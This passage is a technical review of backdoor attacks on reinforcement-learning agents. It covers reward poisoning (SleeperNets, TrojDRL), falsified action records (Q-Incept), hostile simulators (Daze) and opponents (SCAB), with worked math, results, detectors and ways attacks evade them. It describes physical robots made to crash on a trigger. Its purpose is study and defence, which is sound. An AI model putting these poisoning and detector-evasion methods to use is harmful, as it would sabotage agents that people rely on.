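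Changing a reward also changes the advantages of earlier steps. If someone puts the trigger into the last state of the three-step episode used earlier, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, and adds 1 to the last reward, the last advantage rises by 1, the one before it by $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and the first by $0.72^2 \approx 0.518$. The first two actions had nothing to do with the trigger, but their advantages are now more than three times as large. Over many batches, changes like these teach the agent to seek or avoid situations where triggers appear.

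The remedy, from the attacker's point of view, is to subtract the discounted change from the reward one step earlier, here $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$:

| Step | Original advantage | Last reward raised by 1 | With the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0.748 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.264 | 0.984 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 1.200 | 1.200 |

The offset overcorrects slightly at first because generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.8$ passes back only part of the last reward but counts the change one step earlier in full. Once the critic learns that the triggered state is worth 1 more, the first two advantages return to exactly 0.264 and 0.230.

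Dynamic poisoning contains such an offset. When the agent moves from an ordinary state $s$ into a triggered one, the attacker changes the reward for that step to

$$R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s') - \gamma V(\delta(s'))$$

where $s'$ is the next state without the trigger. The discounted value of the triggered state, $\gamma V(\delta(s'))$, then cancels the last term, which leaves $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')$. This is what the step would have been worth without the attack.

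Suppose the delivery robot's junction is worth 7.33, but only 0.05 when it has a sticker, because the robot rarely drives ahead there. Without the offset, the step leading to the junction would seem to lose $0.9 \times (7.33 - 0.05) \approx 6.55$, and the robot would learn to avoid the junction. The attacker adds 6.55 to that step's reward to cancel the loss.

### The guarantee and its premises

Rathbun and colleagues combine these results into a guarantee for dynamic poisoning. The learner finds an optimal policy for the altered task. The value of a triggered state equals the probability of taking the target action there, which cannot exceed 1, so every such policy takes that action with probability 1. These policies are also optimal in the original task, because ordinary states keep their original values.

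The last claim follows from the offset, which makes the values of ordinary states satisfy the same equations in both tasks. Those equations have only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. If $D$ is the largest difference between the two sets of values, averaging over next states and multiplying by $\gamma$ leaves a difference of at most $\gamma D$. So $D \le \gamma D$, which is possible only if $D = 0$.

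**Finding an optimal policy.** Rathbun and colleagues describe their guarantee as holding "in the limit", but real training stops after a set number of steps. The theorem by Sutton and colleagues guarantees only a locally optimal policy, under conditions that deep networks seldom meet. Early progress can also be slow if the agent has learned to avoid the target action. In a triggered state, the average push on that action's logit is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the action's current probability. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01.

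The guarantee allows a bonus of any positive size and any nonzero poisoning rate, but in the experiments the attack could fail when either was small. On Highway Merge, a simulated driving task, the attack with full cancellation and a small bonus had an average success rate of 33.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 57.7 points. One success and two almost complete failures would produce those numbers. In another test on the same task, without the cancellation, the success rate was 1.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 95.1% at 0.25% and 100% at 0.5%. The reward scheme was the same in all three cases, so the failure at the lowest rate came from too few altered records.

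**Every optimal policy has the backdoor.** This step follows by algebra if the attacker subtracts the right values, but the attacker doesn't know them. SleeperNets, the attack built on the theory, uses outer-loop access to estimate each value from the discounted rewards later in the same trajectory. For complete episodes, these estimates are right on average but noisy. A systematic error is more serious. If the attacker always estimated the later state's value in the example as 8 instead of 10, the other action would return $-7.2 + 9 = 1.8$, and the agent would prefer it to the target action. This could happen if a rollout stopped before the episode ended, because the sum would leave out the remaining rewards.

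**The policy is also optimal in the original task.** The proof treats the value of each state as a separate number, but a network uses the same weights for every state, so training on triggered pictures also changes its behaviour on ordinary ones. This may partly explain why performance under BadRL fell to 24% of normal on Breakout, although BadRL also lacks the offset. SleeperNets includes the offset, but when Rathbun and colleagues poisoned 5% of steps on Highway Merge, again without cancelling future value, the agents averaged only 77% of a clean agent's return.

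This part of the guarantee also requires that triggered states never occur naturally. Suppose the triggered state in the example sometimes occurs naturally, and both actions then earn an immediate reward of 0. In the genuine records, the return is 0 for the target action and 9 for the other. If a share $q$ of the records is genuine, the average return is $1-q$ for the target action and $9q$ for the other. The target action has the higher average, and the backdoor works, only if $q$ is below 10%. Even then, the agent takes a harmful action whenever the trigger appears by chance, and the owner might notice.

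In their experiments, Rathbun and colleagues could choose triggers that met the condition. For a robot car that senses obstacles with lidar, a laser distance sensor, the trigger was a set of readings that put four vases around the car, in an environment with only one vase. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption for agents trained under safety limits. The condition is harder to meet outside a simulator. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an attacker may control only some of a real robot's sensor readings. The robot can then encounter combinations of trigger and sensor readings that were absent from its training, which the theorem does not cover.

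### SleeperNets on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on PPO agents in six environments, with three training runs for each setting. They compared it with a version of TrojDRL that leaves actions alone and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the benign return as a share of a clean agent's:

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
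|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

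TrojDRL's fixed rewards came close to SleeperNets on Breakout, Q\*bert and Bitcoin trading. In the trading task, the target action was to bet everything on the price falling, but the agent could reverse the bet the next day, so little future reward was at stake. On Highway Merge, the agent had to move left to make room for a car joining the road, and the target action was to move right, which could cause a collision. Rathbun and colleagues believe this made the task the hardest for the two older attacks.

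BadRL's 0.2% on Highway Merge comes from a weakened version of the attack. Rathbun and colleagues left out the trigger adjustment, which Cui and colleagues consider central, so that all three attacks would use the same trigger and differ mainly in how they changed rewards. Cui and colleagues' own hand-made trigger had also failed on Breakout at the lowest poisoning rate. Rathbun and colleagues note that few states in Highway Merge meet BadRL's test for a serious mistake, so the attack rarely altered anything.

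The return figures are less certain than the success rates. On Safety Car, the 96.5% of clean return has a standard deviation of 25.4 points and is the best result from six settings, which combined two bonus sizes with three strengths of cancellation. The other five settings kept between 73.6% and 94.0% of the clean return, and the backdoor worked every time in all six. For each of the older attacks, there were only two settings to choose from.

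### Which part of the attack matters

Rathbun and colleagues varied how much of the future value SleeperNets subtracts. On Car Racing, the attack's success rate was 22% to 23% with no subtraction, depending on the size of the bonus, and 97% to 100% with full subtraction. On Highway Merge with small bonuses, subtraction raised the better of the two results from 83.5% to 99.3%. It was unnecessary on Breakout, Safety Car and Bitcoin trading, where success was at least 99.9% without it. In one Bitcoin setting, subtracting half the future value produced an average success rate of 66.7%, which is what two successes and one complete failure would give.

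In another comparison, on Highway Merge, all three attacks used the same bonus and penalty, with the cancellation switched off. SleeperNets still did much better. Its success rate ranged from 84% to 100% as the constant grew, while TrojDRL's rose from 4% to about 57%. TrojDRL passed 90% only when it poisoned 2.5% of the steps, ten times the rate at which SleeperNets reached 95%. At that higher rate, TrojDRL's agents lost 11% of their return.

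Rathbun and colleagues attribute this gap to outer-loop access, which lets the attacker see the finished trajectory. Their test cannot confirm this, because the published version of SleeperNets also offsets the reward one step before the trigger, and the older attacks do not. Testing SleeperNets without the offset would show how much of the gap comes from outer-loop access.

The SleeperNets experiments used simple hand-made triggers, so they also don't show how much the choice of trigger matters. *TooBadRL* later optimized when to insert the trigger, which parts of the observation to change and what values to give them. Its attack succeeded against PPO at rates between 97% and 99.9% on four control tasks, while normal performance stayed close to that of a clean agent.

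### Rewards that stand out

Dynamic poisoning must subtract as much as the agent stands to gain, so there is no general limit on the size of the altered rewards. Rathbun and colleagues call this the main limitation of SleeperNets and say that an owner who scans the rewards for outliers may find the attack more easily. In the worked example, an ordinary reward is 1 and the altered one is −9. If the later state were worth 100, the altered reward would be −90.

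The offset also leaves traces. The delivery robot's only possible rewards are −10, 0 and 10, so an owner who checks the stored rewards against these values would immediately catch the 6.55 that the attacker adds on the way to the junction. If a task has continuous rewards, the owner would instead have to compare each reward with the usual range or recompute it from the recorded state and action.

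An attacker could subtract less to keep the rewards looking ordinary, but on Car Racing the backdoor then mostly failed. Limiting rewards has a similar effect if the owner's code does it after the tampering. If the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the −9 in the example becomes −1, and the other action returns 8 again.

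## Backdoors under reward limits

Many training programs already limit rewards, for reasons unrelated to security. These limits can defeat attacks that depend on extreme rewards, but an attacker who can also falsify the agent's recorded actions does not need extreme rewards.

### Why training code limits rewards

In many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, the size of an update is proportional to the returns, so a learning rate that suits a game with one-point rewards would be far too high for a game with thousand-point rewards. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that clipping rewards to a fixed range makes the updates comparable, so engineers can use the same settings for many tasks.

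With clipping, however, the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that in most Atari games, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. Suppose the delivery robot also lost 1 point for bumping into a wall. With rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, a bump would count as much as a fall down the stairs.

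Code for simulated robots usually scales rewards before clipping them. Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers* includes a standard wrapper for scaling, and *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) uses both steps in its PPO experiments. An ICLR Blog Track post found no clear evidence that clipping after scaling helps learning.

Rathbun and colleagues describe both clipping and normalization as obstacles to the earlier attacks, but scaling alone is a weak obstacle. Dividing every reward by 3 also divides every return by 3, so the action with the highest return stays the same. The usual clip at 10 after scaling is also loose, because it affects only rewards more than ten times the running standard deviation, and an attacker may not need rewards that large. The tight clip used for Atari is a much stronger limit if it comes after the tampering.

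### A detector for impossible rewards

An owner who knows the lowest and highest rewards a task can produce, $L$ and $U$, can flag everything outside them:

$$D(r) = \begin{cases} \text{adversarial} & \text{if } r < L \text{ or } r > U \\ \text{benign} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On the Atari game Q\*bert, where clipped rewards lie between 0 and 1, the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. The detector catches these without flagging any genuine reward or affecting what the agent learns. If the owner also clips rewards, the detector should run first, because clipping would bring the out-of-range rewards back into the normal range.

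The reward range should come from the task definition, because an attacker who tampers early enough can widen a range estimated from training data. The time-limit correction in Stable-Baselines3 can cause false alarms by pushing a genuine reward out of range, so the owner has to keep the uncorrected reward and check that.

Whether the range limit stops an attack depends on the task. Within the limits, the most an attacker can do with the reward in a triggered state is to pay $U$ for the target action and $L$ for any other. Write $V_{\text{target}}$ and $V_{\text{other}}$ for the values of the states that follow. The target action has the higher return only if

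$$\gamma\,(V_{\text{other}} - V_{\text{target}}) < U - L$$

The limit protects states where the target action would reduce future return by more than the width of the reward range. In the small task from the previous section, the target action ends the episode and the other action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target action reduces future return by 9 and the reward range has a width of 1, so the backdoor fails.

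The delivery robot has no such protection. Its rewards run from −10 to 10, a width of 20, and driving down the stairs makes it miss a delivery worth 8.1. If the attacker changes the reward for the fall from −10 to 10 and gives left turns −10, driving ahead returns 10 and turning left returns $-10 + 8.1 = -1.9$. Both altered rewards also occur in honest training. To catch them, the owner would have to notice that the robot received a delivery reward at the junction, where no delivery is possible.

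In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who can change each reward by a limited amount and wants to control the whole policy. They derived a lower threshold for this limit, below which no such attack can succeed, and an upper one, above which an attack is possible. A reward limit is therefore a proven defence only if it keeps the possible changes below the lower threshold for that task.

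Some attackers also try to keep their changes small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, altered only rewards and penalized their attack for the size of each change. They trained PPO agents on two simulated walking robots, with a narrow range of head angles as the trigger. Performance fell by up to 82.31% on one robot and 71.27% on the other when the trigger was present, compared with 2.18% and 4.59% when it was absent. A detector that checks only for large rewards could miss such an attack.

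### Crediting the target action with another action's outcome

Rathbun and colleagues get round the reward limit by changing the stored action as well as the reward. In the small task, the agent starts in a state without the trigger, takes the other action and goes on to earn 1 on every later step. The attacker then adds the trigger to the stored observation, replaces the stored action with the target action and sets the immediate reward to 1. According to the record, the target action earned 1 and led to a future worth 9:

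| Tampering, with rewards between 0 and 1 | Return of target action | Return of other action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 1 | 9 |
| Rewards, and forcing the agent to take the target action | 1 | 9 |
| Rewards, and a false record of the action | $1 + 9 = 10$ | 9 |

TrojDRL's stronger version forces the agent to take the target action during training. This gives the agent more real experience of the action, but the action still ends the episode with a return of 1. Suppose half of the triggered records contain the target action. With forced actions, the average return is 5, so the target action has an advantage of −4 and PPO makes it less likely. With false records, the average return is 9.5 and the advantage is +0.5, so PPO makes it more likely.

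Further training does not correct the false record, because the attacker adds the trigger only after the agent has acted. During training, the agent therefore never takes the target action in response to the trigger, and it does not experience what follows until after deployment.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had already shown the value of combining changes to rewards with changes to actions in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker sits between the agent and its environment, wants to dictate the agent's whole policy, and tampers only when the agent departs from the policy the attacker wants. If rewards have no limits, changing them is enough. If altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, there are some tasks where no attack that changes only rewards can succeed, and some where no attack that changes only actions can.

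An attack that changes both the agent's actions and its rewards succeeds against any learner that meets a standard efficiency condition. Whenever the agent chooses an action other than the target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. All actions then have the same consequences, but only the target action earns a reward. Over $T$ episodes, the total tampering grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so training for a hundred times as many episodes requires only about ten times as much tampering. Rathbun and colleagues instead leave the environment alone and give the target action credit for the consequences of a better one.

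### The guarantee and the attack

Rathbun and colleagues prove their result for an altered task in which taking the target action in a triggered state always has the same consequences as taking the best available action, so the target action is at least as good as any other. They also show that the best policy for the altered task is still optimal in the original one.

This follows from comparing the best policy for the altered task with a second policy, which plays the original task perfectly and takes the target action whenever it sees the trigger. The second policy earns at least as much in the altered task as in the original, because the alteration replaces the target action's consequences with the best available ones. The best policy for the altered task earns the same in both. If it played the original task less than perfectly, the second policy would earn more than it in the altered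 task, which is impossible.

The proof has a gap when rewards are sparse. As in dynamic reward poisoning, the attacker has to offset any bonus by lowering the reward one step earlier. If that reward is already at the lower limit, the attacker can't add a bonus. Both actions in the example are then worth 9, so the agent has no reason to prefer the target action.

Q-Incept, the practical attack, differs from the theory in two ways. First, it sets altered rewards to the highest or lowest value seen so far and adjusts the earlier reward only as far as the limits allow. This raised success rates in tests, but it breaks the exact cancellation that the proof relies on. Second, Q-Incept can't make the environment follow the best action, so it uses its own estimate of each action's value to find steps where the agent happened to act well, and relabels those. It also uses steps where the agent acted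 badly, to make the alternatives to the target action look worse when the trigger is present.

### Results on seven environments

Rathbun and colleagues trained PPO agents in seven environments, with five training runs for each setting. No attack could use rewards outside the range of genuine rewards observed so far. They set SleeperNets and TrojDRL to push rewards as far as the limits allowed, so that Q-Incept would have no advantage in the size of its changes. These are the attack success rates at the higher of two poisoning rates:

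| Environment | Target action | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | Do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
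| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The reward limit had a large effect on the older attacks. On Highway Merge, SleeperNets had reached a 100% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.5% without the limit, but reached only 1.5% with it, even at a poisoning rate of 10%. The limit provided almost no protection on Breakout, where a wrong move often has no consequence, unlike in Frogger, where one can end the attempt.

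More poisoning sometimes made the older attacks less successful. On Frogger, SleeperNets' success rate fell from 45.9% to 0% when the poisoning rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. This may be because its poisoned records still contain the target action's real consequences, so adding more of them gives the agent more evidence against that action. Q-Incept's success rate rose from 89.5% to 100% over the same increase. On Q\*bert, Q-Incept's success rate was 98.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.03%, but only 21.1% at 0.01%.

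Without the trigger, agents attacked with Q-Incept mostly performed about as well as or better than those attacked with the other methods. Pacman was an exception, with an average score of 583 under Q-Incept, compared with 666 under SleeperNets and 671 under TrojDRL. Pacman scores varied by more than 100 points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

Rathbun and colleagues tested which part of Q-Incept mattered by removing the false action records while keeping the reward changes and the method of choosing steps. On CAGE-2, the success rate stayed below 5%, compared with 93.2% for the full attack. This is strong evidence that the attack needs false records in that environment, but CAGE-2 is also where Q-Incept changed the largest share of actions. Removing the false records would probably matter much less on Breakout, where the older attacks succeeded without them.

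The altered rewards on Q\*bert looked the same as genuine ones, so the range detector would not flag them. An independent log of what the environment sent would still reveal each altered reward, and the stored-probability check described earlier could reveal many of the changed actions.

### Two harder environments

Rathbun and colleagues suggest three reasons why Highway Merge was difficult to poison. Its rewards are always positive, which rules out penalties for ignoring the target action. Agents also learn the task quickly. Finally, a crash ends the episode at once, so an agent that takes the target action can lose a lot of future reward. They suggest that owners might be able to design tasks that resist backdoors.

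The experiments don't show which of these properties matters most. Rewards on Q\*bert never fall below zero either, and Q-Incept succeeded there every time. Highway Merge trained for 100,000 steps, so a 10% poisoning rate allowed about 10,000 altered steps. About 3,000 were enough for complete success on Safety Car, so the short training run doesn't simply leave too few steps to alter.

When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attack a value estimate trained on the task in advance, its success rate on Highway Merge rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. The agent's fast learning had evidently protected it partly by leaving the attacker little time to learn which actions were good. An attacker with their own copy of the simulator could train the estimate beforehand, so fast learning isn't a reliable protection for agents trained in a public simulator.

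Rathbun and colleagues suspect that CAGE-2 was harder to attack because it has many possible actions and because the target action was a poor choice in every state. But raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 1.5% brought Q-Incept's success rate to 100%, with no clear loss of normal performance. In both environments, the attack needed more poisoning but still worked. A direct test of how task design affects the attack would change one property at a time, for example by letting a Highway Merge episode continue after a crash, and measure how much poisoning the attack then needs.

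### Rewards that agree with the critic

An owner could look for rewards that are within range but surprising given the critic's value estimates. If the critic values a state at 5 and the next state at 5, with $\gamma = 0.9$, these values imply a reward of about 0.5. A reward of 1 is possible here but produces a TD error of 0.5, and a cluster of such errors around one visual pattern would be suspicious.

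*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) describes SpecDRL, an attack that makes this kind of monitoring less useful. SpecDRL keeps altered rewards consistent with the value estimates to within a small tolerance and limits how far the overall return can move. It also places triggers where the agent's observations are least sensitive to change and concentrates on the most influential steps. Its success rate was close to 100% across 12 Atari games, and the agents still performed their normal tasks well.

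A reward can be consistent with the value estimates and still fall outside the task's reward range, so a range check could catch some of SpecDRL's rewards. But a monitor that relies on large TD errors or unusual returns would have much less to detect. Comparing each stored reward with a trusted log would reveal a change of any size, but it would miss the reward-free simulator attack that Rathbun and colleagues published in 2026.

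## Backdoors through simulators, supplied agents and libraries

SleeperNets, TrojDRL and Q-Incept all require an attacker who can rewrite the agent's rewards during training. Several researchers doubt that someone with that much access would bother with a backdoor. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fox in the Henhouse* that this degree of control "would obviate the need to attack".

### The objection from realism

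An intruder who can write to the training machine's memory can steal the policy, ruin the run or swap in another policy. The intruder could also edit the finished weights, which can plant a backdoor within minutes and without training data, according to *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*. Poisoning the rewards is slower and riskier, because the intruder has to understand the owner's private code and keep a script running unnoticed during training. Even Rathbun and colleagues, who designed SleeperNets, now call such access unrealistic.

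One reply is that a backdoor outlasts the break-in. The owner may copy the policy onto a thousand robots that the intruder could never reach, and all of them will behave well until the trigger appears. That explains why an intruder would want a backdoor, but not why they would plant it by poisoning the rewards instead of editing the weights, which are on the same machine. Poisoning makes most sense if the owner hashes the weights when training ends and would notice a later edit. The owner would then have to have left the training machine poorly guarded despite guarding the finished file well.

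The critics stand to benefit from this argument, because each proposes an attack that needs less access. These attacks rely on things that owners choose to use, such as a simulator, an opponent to train against or a software library.

### A simulator that takes away control

Daze, the reward-free simulator attack that Rathbun and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, changes which action the simulator carries out.

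On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger, leaves everything else unchanged and lets the agent choose again. If the agent responds with any other action, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for a while and marks the observations so that the agent can recognize this "dazed" condition.

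Suppose the delivery robot is at the junction with a sticker in view, and the target action is to drive ahead to the stairs. Without the sticker, the junction is worth 7.95. If the robot chooses "ahead", it stays where it is and the sticker disappears. One step later it is at an ordinary junction, so the choice returns

$$0.9 \times 7.95 \approx 7.16$$

If the robot turns left, the simulator picks one of the three actions at random. Even if the robot regains control after that single action, its average return is only

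$$\frac{8.1 + 6.56 - 10}{3} \approx 1.55$$

If the robot chooses "ahead" half the time, the junction with the sticker is worth about 4.35. The target action then has an advantage of about +2.8, and PPO makes it more likely.

Every reward in this record is correct. When a random action sent the robot down the stairs in the simulation, the owner's code correctly gave it −10. But during training, choosing "ahead" with the sticker in view never makes the robot fall. That happens only after deployment, in a building where nothing intercepts its choice. Q-Incept also credits the target action with the outcome of a better one, but it has to falsify the stored action to do so.

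### What Daze assumes

Daze works because acting at random is usually a bad idea. Rathbun and colleagues assume that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. This is true of most tasks people train agents for, so the attacker doesn't need to know the owner's task. That helps an attacker who publishes a general-purpose simulator and can't predict what people will use it for.

The assumption fails at a junction with two equally short corridors and no stairs, where a random turn does not reduce the agent's return. Rathbun and colleagues still expect the attack to work in such cases, because the agent will probably reach other states where random actions do reduce its return.

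Under this assumption, they prove that every optimal policy for the altered task takes the target action whenever the trigger is present. They also prove that such a policy is optimal in the original task, because an agent that always takes the target action never loses control. Like the SleeperNets guarantee, this guarantee covers only optimal policies and triggers that never occur naturally.

In the theory behind the attack, when an agent takes the target action, the next state follows as if the agent had chosen its action without seeing the trigger. In practice, the simulator has no access to the policy and can't compute that choice, so it returns the same state a second time. A robot in mid-stride can't freeze for one step while keeping its speed, so an owner who records the simulator's states could search for such repeats.

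The random actions also leave traces, because the robot moves in ways that its commands don't explain. But many simulators disturb actions on purpose to prepare a policy for imperfect hardware. The owner would have to switch those disturbances off before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

### Daze on simulated tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested Daze on three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a running robot (Half Cheetah), a hopping one (Hopper) and an arm that reaches for a point (Reacher). They trained PPO agents with a poisoning rate of 1% and five runs per setting. The target action set every motor command to −1, which made the robots fall over or stop. An action counted as a success if every command was within 0.2 of that value.

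| Task | Daze | TrojDRL, adapted | SleeperNets, adapted | Benign return, Daze | Return, clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

The two older attacks were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous actions by making the altered reward depend on the distance from the target action, but suggest that a better adaptation may be necessary. The low figures therefore don't show that reward poisoning must fail on continuous actions. Daze also altered more of the training. The trigger appeared in 1% of steps, and steps in which the agent had no control added another 2.0% on Half Cheetah, 0.3% on Hopper and 0.19% on Reacher. However, Rathbun and colleagues report that higher poisoning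 rates didn't help the older attacks.

The success rate depended heavily on the length of the punishment. On Hopper, it was 25% to 40% with the shortest loss of control and 86% to 98% with the longest. A brief loss of control barely changes the return, so PPO has little to learn from.

Daze did even better against TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method, with success rates of at least 99.5% on all three tasks. TD3 learns from its critic's estimate of the next state. Once the critic has learned that the dazed condition leads to low returns, it immediately lowers its estimate for any action that causes that condition. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that PPO gets a noisier signal because it relies more on the rewards that actually follow.

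On four Atari games at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Daze's success rates against PPO were 99.3% on Q\*bert, 99.9% on Frogger, 99.4% on Pacman and 97.6% on Breakout. SleeperNets reached 100% on all four, and Q-Incept at least 99.2%. Daze therefore did almost as well on these games as the best reward attacks, without access to rewards. The agents' normal scores stayed within the usual variation between runs.

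### Two physical robots

The MuJoCo trigger was an extra on/off value in the observation, which has no counterpart in a camera image. For a more realistic test, Rathbun and colleagues trained two robots on simulated depth images, which record the distance to each point in view. One had to wait for another robot to clear an intersection before crossing, and the other had to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a small plus-shaped object in front of the camera.

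In simulation, Daze's success rates were 92.3% at the intersection and 93.2% on the carrying task. The adapted SleeperNets attack reached 99.8% at the intersection, but it lowered the agents' average return from 238 to 159, while Daze lowered it to 227. On the carrying task, Daze's agents earned 11% less than clean ones. The paper lists these simulated results under "Real World Environments".

Rathbun and colleagues then ran the policies on physical robots and hung a plus-shaped piece of foam from the ceiling. In their videos, the first robot begins to stop at the intersection, then drives into the other robot once the foam is in view. The second spins to the left, hits a wall and drops the ball. Plots of the robots' speeds show the same change in behaviour. As far as the researchers know, this is the first time a reinforcement-learning backdoor has caused harmful behaviour in a physical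 robot.

The videos and plots show that a backdoor can carry over from a simulator to hardware, but the paper gives no success rate over repeated physical trials, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Rathbun and colleagues also made the room favourable to transfer by matching its size to the simulation and putting up flat walls to hide the background.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

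An agent needs opponents to learn a competitive game and other drivers to learn to drive, and its owner sometimes gets these from third parties. Liu and colleagues designed a malicious opponent for this situation and called the attack SCAB, for Supply-Chain Backdoor. The opponent reads only its own observations and makes only legal moves. The earlier BACKDOORL attack also used an opponent's moves as the trigger, but its attacker needed full control of the victim's training.

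The SCAB opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it performs the trigger, such as standing still for four steps, and infers from its own view of the game how the learning agent responded. If the agent responded with the sequence of actions the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist. It returns to normal play after giving away a set amount of reward. If the agent responded in any other way, the opponent continues to play normally.

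The agent wins these points within the rules. Because points tend to follow the attacker's sequence, the actions in that sequence get positive advantages, as good moves would. The buffer's records are accurate, so comparing them with a trusted log would show no discrepancies.

However, the reward comes late. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a point won 20 steps after an action adds only about 29% of its value to that action's advantage, until the critic learns to expect it. This delay may be one reason the results vary so much. The table shows the PPO results. The convolutional network receives the last ten frames, while the LSTM network also keeps a memory of earlier ones.

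| Game | Network | Attack success rate | Return, no triggers | Return, triggers on 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Convolutional | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Convolutional | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Convolutional | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

The abstract of *Fox in the Henhouse*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a peak success rate of over 90% and an 80% loss of return with 3% of the data corrupted. Only Boxing with an LSTM and PPO passed 90%. The other main settings, including those with DQN, ranged from 31.4% to 86.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's greater vulnerability to its better modelling of long-term consequences. They also expect the attack to work best in games like Boxing, where each player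 has to respond closely to the other.

In the 2025 version, the 3% is the probability that the opponent starts a trigger at any step of normal play. The opponent plays normally for about 33 steps on average, then spends four steps on the trigger and up to four more checking the response. It departs from normal play on at least a tenth of all steps, and on more when it also loses on purpose. In a comparison on Boxing, SCAB's 91.3% was close to BACKDOORL's 93.6% and TrojDRL's 99.1%. But Liu and colleagues limited TrojDRL to changing 3% of the data, so its 3% and SCAB's 3% measure different things. They also chose the setting in which SCAB does best.

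The attack sometimes makes the agent perform noticeably worse even when no trigger is present. The convolutional Pong agent scored 15.3 against a normal opponent, compared with 18.9 for an agent trained without the attack. In a pushing game with continuous actions, the backdoor worked 78% of the time, but the agent's return without triggers fell from −24.4 to −42.7. An owner who knew the normal score would notice that something had gone wrong but might not know the cause.

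Training against several opponents did not prevent the backdoor in Liu and colleagues' tests. Restricting what the supplier can deliver looks more promising. The malicious opponent has to keep a running total of the reward it has given away and switch between several modes of play, which requires a little extra code beyond an ordinary neural network. An owner who accepts only a file of weights and loads it into a standard network would therefore block the present version. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a later version could work without the extra code.

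### A patch on the floor and an untouched laser

An attacker's access can also be limited after training, when the attacker has to show the robot the trigger. In a simulation, the attacker can write the trigger into any part of the observation, but in a real building, the attacker can put a patch on the floor and cannot control the distances that the robot's laser sensor measures.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, from January 2026, tested this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its policy used a camera image and 36 laser readings to steer around obstacles to a goal. The backdoor may fail if the patch appears with laser readings that differ from those in the poisoned records, which can happen as the robot moves.

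The paper compared three earlier attacks with a new one, DGBA, at a poisoning rate of 5%. All training took place in simulation, and the results come from the physical robot. A trial counted as a success if the robot carried out the attacker's behaviour after seeing the patch.

| Attack | Attack success rate, PPO | Attack success rate, TRPO | Reached the goal without the patch, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
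| None | – | – | 91.1% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 43.9% | 85.6% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 46.5% | 87.3% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 11.9% | 88.7% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 76.3% | 89.1% |

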